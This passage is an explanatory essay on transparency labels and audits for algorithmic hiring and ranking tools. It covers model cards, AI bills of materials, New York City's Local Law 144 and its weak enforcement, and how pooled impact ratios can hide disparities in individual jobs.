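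Converting the same material into a machine-readable format does not fill these gaps. An AI bill of materials is a structured list of a model's datasets, licences and other components. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models. Every required field was present, but information on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact was often missing. A label can thus be computable in Stoyanovich and Howe's sense and still give little help in judging fitness for use.

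Language models can write the missing prose if they are given source documents. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, generated cards for 48 models from the models' papers and technical files. Twenty-six cards were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. The errors came mainly from speculation and citations that did not match the text. Sections that required interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations, resembled the human-written versions least. Access to a paper made the most difference, while configuration files hardly mattered.

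These were favourable conditions, because Toma and colleagues chose popular models whose existing cards had at least 1,000 words, over four times the median that Laufer and colleagues found. Newer language models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they can't describe how a developer obtained consent if nobody recorded it. In the experiment, the language model summarised documents afterwards, whereas the 2019 essay proposed measuring the data during processing.

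*AdaQE-CG* (2026) tries to fill the gaps in a model's card by first searching the model's paper and then completing the remaining fields with the help of cards for similar models. This may work for technical details that related models share, but for consent or known harms it could make a card look complete with information that belongs to another model. Toma and colleagues took a more cautious approach in a second tool, which rearranges existing cards into a standard template. It lost a median of 4.5% of the items of information in each card, but they instructed it to write "Not available" wherever the original had no information, which is safer than a plausible guess for someone judging whether a model is fit for use.

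## Disclosure by the producer or checks by outsiders

Even when software computes a label, the company whose product is labeled often runs that software. Some researchers want the public to rely less on such disclosures and more on checks of systems already in use. They argue that systems that learn from data keep changing and can be too complex to explain, and that other systems are kept secret for commercial or privacy reasons. In their 2016 post, Stoyanovich and Goodman cite several proposals of this kind. Kroll and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its program without revealing anything else. For example, a lender could prove, without revealing its formula, that it scored every applicant by the same one. Sandvig and colleagues propose audits of how systems perform. Perel and Elkin-Koren propose reverse engineering,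 in which outsiders feed a system test cases and infer its rules from the results.

Stoyanovich and Goodman accept all these methods as valid but object to who has to do the work. A proof is useful only to someone who already knows what to ask. The lender's proof would not show that the formula disadvantages a group nobody had thought about. People who design their own test cases may find what they expected to find. Checking can also be expensive and find nothing, and the people affected bear the cost. Stoyanovich and Goodman would place the burden on the "least cost avoider", a legal term for the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. That is usually the vendor, which already has the program and can describe it once for everybody, even if only partially.

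This is a good argument about cost, but it leaves out that the vendor also gains most from a flattering label. The vendor can produce one without lying, because it decides which groups to compare and how many positions count as the top. For example, it could choose a top-k so short that the ranking cannot fail the fairness test for a small minority. So someone else has to check the label. Anyone can do this for CSRankings, whose data are public, but an employer's applicant records are private, so a checker would need special access.

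A label would make the checker's job easier because it contains definite claims to test. In principle, a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had calculated its label correctly from data it cannot publish. Stoyanovich and Goodman end their post by calling for tools that support external audits, so they did not intend the label to replace those audits.

### An audit of two personality tests

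Stoyanovich later carried out an external audit with a team that included data scientists, a sociologist, an industrial-organizational psychologist and an investigative journalist. They examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that compute personality profiles of job applicants from documents such as résumés. The team tested the vendors' own assumption that a person's scores should not depend on irrelevant features of the input, rather than whether personality predicts performance at work.

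Stoyanovich (2023) reports in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* that both products failed. Crystal frequently produced different scores for the same résumé in PDF and in plain text. Humantic AI produced different scores for a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile, and the team found that it also often linked data incorrectly. Crystal's result is more damaging because a PDF and its text contain the same words, so nothing about the applicant can explain the different scores, whereas a résumé and a LinkedIn profile usually differ somewhat in content.

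The team tested the tools against the vendors' own assumption, which reduced the risk of the confirmation bias that Stoyanovich and Goodman had seen in test cases. The audit also found that a résumé's file format could affect its score, which a label could easily miss even if it accurately listed the résumé as an ingredient. The Stability widget in Ranking Facts would not have helped, because it works from a finished table, and file format is not normally a column in that table. A comparison of how often the tool selects men and women could also miss the problem, because a tool that scored people at random would select both at about the same rate and appear fair.

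### What New York requires and what Stoyanovich asked for

New York City first tried to make its own agencies' algorithms more transparent. In 2018 it set up a task force on automated decision systems that included Stoyanovich. *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, calls these efforts troubled and describes how the city then turned to commercial hiring software. This led to Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and began to apply in July 2023. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers may not use such a tool in the city without a bias audit and the required notices.

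Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to repeat the bias audit every year and the employer to publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, the share of a group's applicants that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is grounds for further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

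Stoyanovich testified on the law's rules in June 2022, November 2022 and January 2023. She asked for considerably more than the law requires:

| | Stoyanovich's proposal | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Before someone applies | A "posting label" that briefly summarises the screening process and its factors | A notice that the employer uses a tool, and of the qualifications and characteristics it assesses |
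| After a rejection | A "decision label" that compares the applicant with the job's requirements and with other applicants, and explains how the tool obtained its information | No explanation of the decision |
| Scope of the audit | Age and disability as well as race and gender, whether the tool works, and whether its factors are relevant to the job | Impact ratios for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these |
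| Format | A simple, standard label that job seekers help to design and test | No standard label |

The 2022 testimony explicitly bases both labels on the nutritional label. Someone who learned from a decision label that she lacked a qualification could take a certification exam before applying again. Stoyanovich also told the department that she considered the law's notices more important than its bias audits, because applicants cannot contest a decision if they do not know which criteria the tool used.

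DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) refers to a right to opt out of the tool by requesting another selection process, but *Null Compliance* points out that the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Most applicants can therefore be sure of avoiding the tool only by not applying.

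In their 2016 proposal, Stoyanovich and Goodman wanted the vendor to disclose. The law instead puts the duty on employers, because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. Most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the training data, so the vendor could often disclose more easily.

### Why a missing notice proves little

*Null Compliance* examined how employers were applying the law in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, most of which had recently hired the university's graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

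They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York at the time, and these had published 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

The researchers give seven possible explanations for a missing document, and some of them do not involve breaking the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and then withheld the result, posted the documents where nobody could find them, or sent the notice by email or post after people applied. Sending the notice this way is legal, but the students could not have seen it because they did not submit applications. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell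 a breach from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers can often say this because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. The second condition depends on weights, which are as poor a guide to influence here as in a ranking. If a tool's score has a weight of 0.3 and education and experience have 0.35 each, the tool appears not to meet this condition, even if applicants' marks for education and experience are so close that the tool's score determines their order.

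Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and an audit with a ratio below 0.8 could be evidence in one. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. The published ratios probably make hiring tools in general look better than they are.

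The study is weak evidence about Ranking Facts. The documents were legal notices and tables of ratios, with no ranking, recipe or stability graph. Nobody tested whether applicants could understand a well-designed label. The study does suggest that companies will disclose little if they can decide whether the duty applies to them.

### Enforcement since the first months

Two years of official enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints, but DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the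 department received very few complaints and did not check whether its system was capturing them. Stoyanovich and Goodman had feared a similar result if checks were left to the people affected.

But the Comptroller's staff also found that publishing audits achieves little unless someone competent reads them. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, which include interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools. That would let it test an employer's claim to be exempt, which the Cornell students could not do.

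The city has since become more active. The department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect employees. Self-reporting also remains a concern in the city's own use of AI. According to City & State (2026), a later state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which systems they use.

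Connecticut will require disclosure but not an audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants the tool's trade name and purpose, which personal data it analyses and how, and where the data come from. This is fairly close to a posting label. But Cunningham and Witt note that legislators dropped an earlier requirement to state the main reasons for a rejection, so Connecticut will have nothing like the decision label.

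### How pooled figures hide single jobs

An accurate figure can still mislead if it combines too many jobs. Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 130 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.85 |

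The combined ratio is above 0.8, but the ratio for job A is far below that. A Black applicant for job A does not benefit from the better treatment of other people in job B.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in real data. They obtained about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommends or rejects each applicant. The data cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, before Local Law 144 took effect.

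Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, counting a disparity only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. For Black applicants, 772 positions had enough data. Of these, 136 met both conditions, and 82 (10.6% of the 772) still did after correcting for the number of tests. Those 82 positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

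If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded at this stage. The average gap is about 29 percentage points, compared with a pooled gap of about six. Some of this difference is inevitable, because these positions were chosen for their large gaps. The true number of affected positions may be higher, because more than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups in the study.

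The findings do not prove that any employer broke the law, and they may not apply to other kinds of screening, such as software that reads résumés. They do show how both disclosure and limited checks can miss a problem. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published pooled results that gave no cause for concern. The company also funded a study in which outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that it constrained them in training to avoid such disparities. Bommasani and colleagues could report more because they had outcome data for every position and pymetrics could not veto their results. But they had this access only because the company agreed to it. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider making access compulsory.

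Local Law 144 may encourage the same mistake. The city's guidance describes a vendor that gives an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all the data. Many employers in the Cornell study had posted their vendor's report, so the 18 audit reports included only 13 different ones. Ranking Facts would avoid this problem if an employer generated a label for each job, because every label describes a single ranking. Small samples would then be a problem, since more than half of the pymetrics positions had too little data on Black applicants to test.

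### Whether people can use what they read

The students in the Cornell study often failed to find a report or notice within 30 minutes, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. Only 31% of the documents they recorded as possible audit reports were audit reports. That figure overstates the confusion, because the researchers had told them to record anything plausible, but the students also had training that ordinary applicants lack. None of the reports included enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply. The law does not even require them to include an explanation that a lower ratio means a greater disparity, and the reports contain no figures for the human reviewers who might replace the tool.

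A clearer label would fix some of this, but it would not necessarily help job seekers. *Null Compliance* reviews research on other kinds of disclosure and concludes that they help only some people in some circumstances. In one field experiment, equal-opportunity statements in job advertisements reduced applications from minority job seekers. A posting label could also put off the people it was meant to protect. This is a good reason to follow Stoyanovich's advice and test labels with job seekers first.

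Applicants also need something they can do with the information. Pymetrics, for example, keeps an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, and some employers share the same model. Someone who applies to two such employers may think she has two chances, but she will get the same score both times. If the label on a job posting named the vendor and explained this, she would know to apply elsewhere. However, she has fewer alternatives if many employers use the same vendor. In a simulation, Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

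US law requires food labels and fixes their units, and a laboratory can check the sodium figure on a packet by measuring the contents. No law requires a Ranking Facts label, and its results depend on choices such as the length of the top-k and the scale of the scores. Outsiders can use open data to check a label for CSRankings, but not one for a hiring tool. Local Law 144 is legally binding and sets a standard ratio, but so far there has been little effective checking. Food labels may also lead companies to change recipes to avoid printing an unflattering number. Similarly, one employer in the Cornell study said that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. Whether that made its hiring fairer depends on the people who now do the screening, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.
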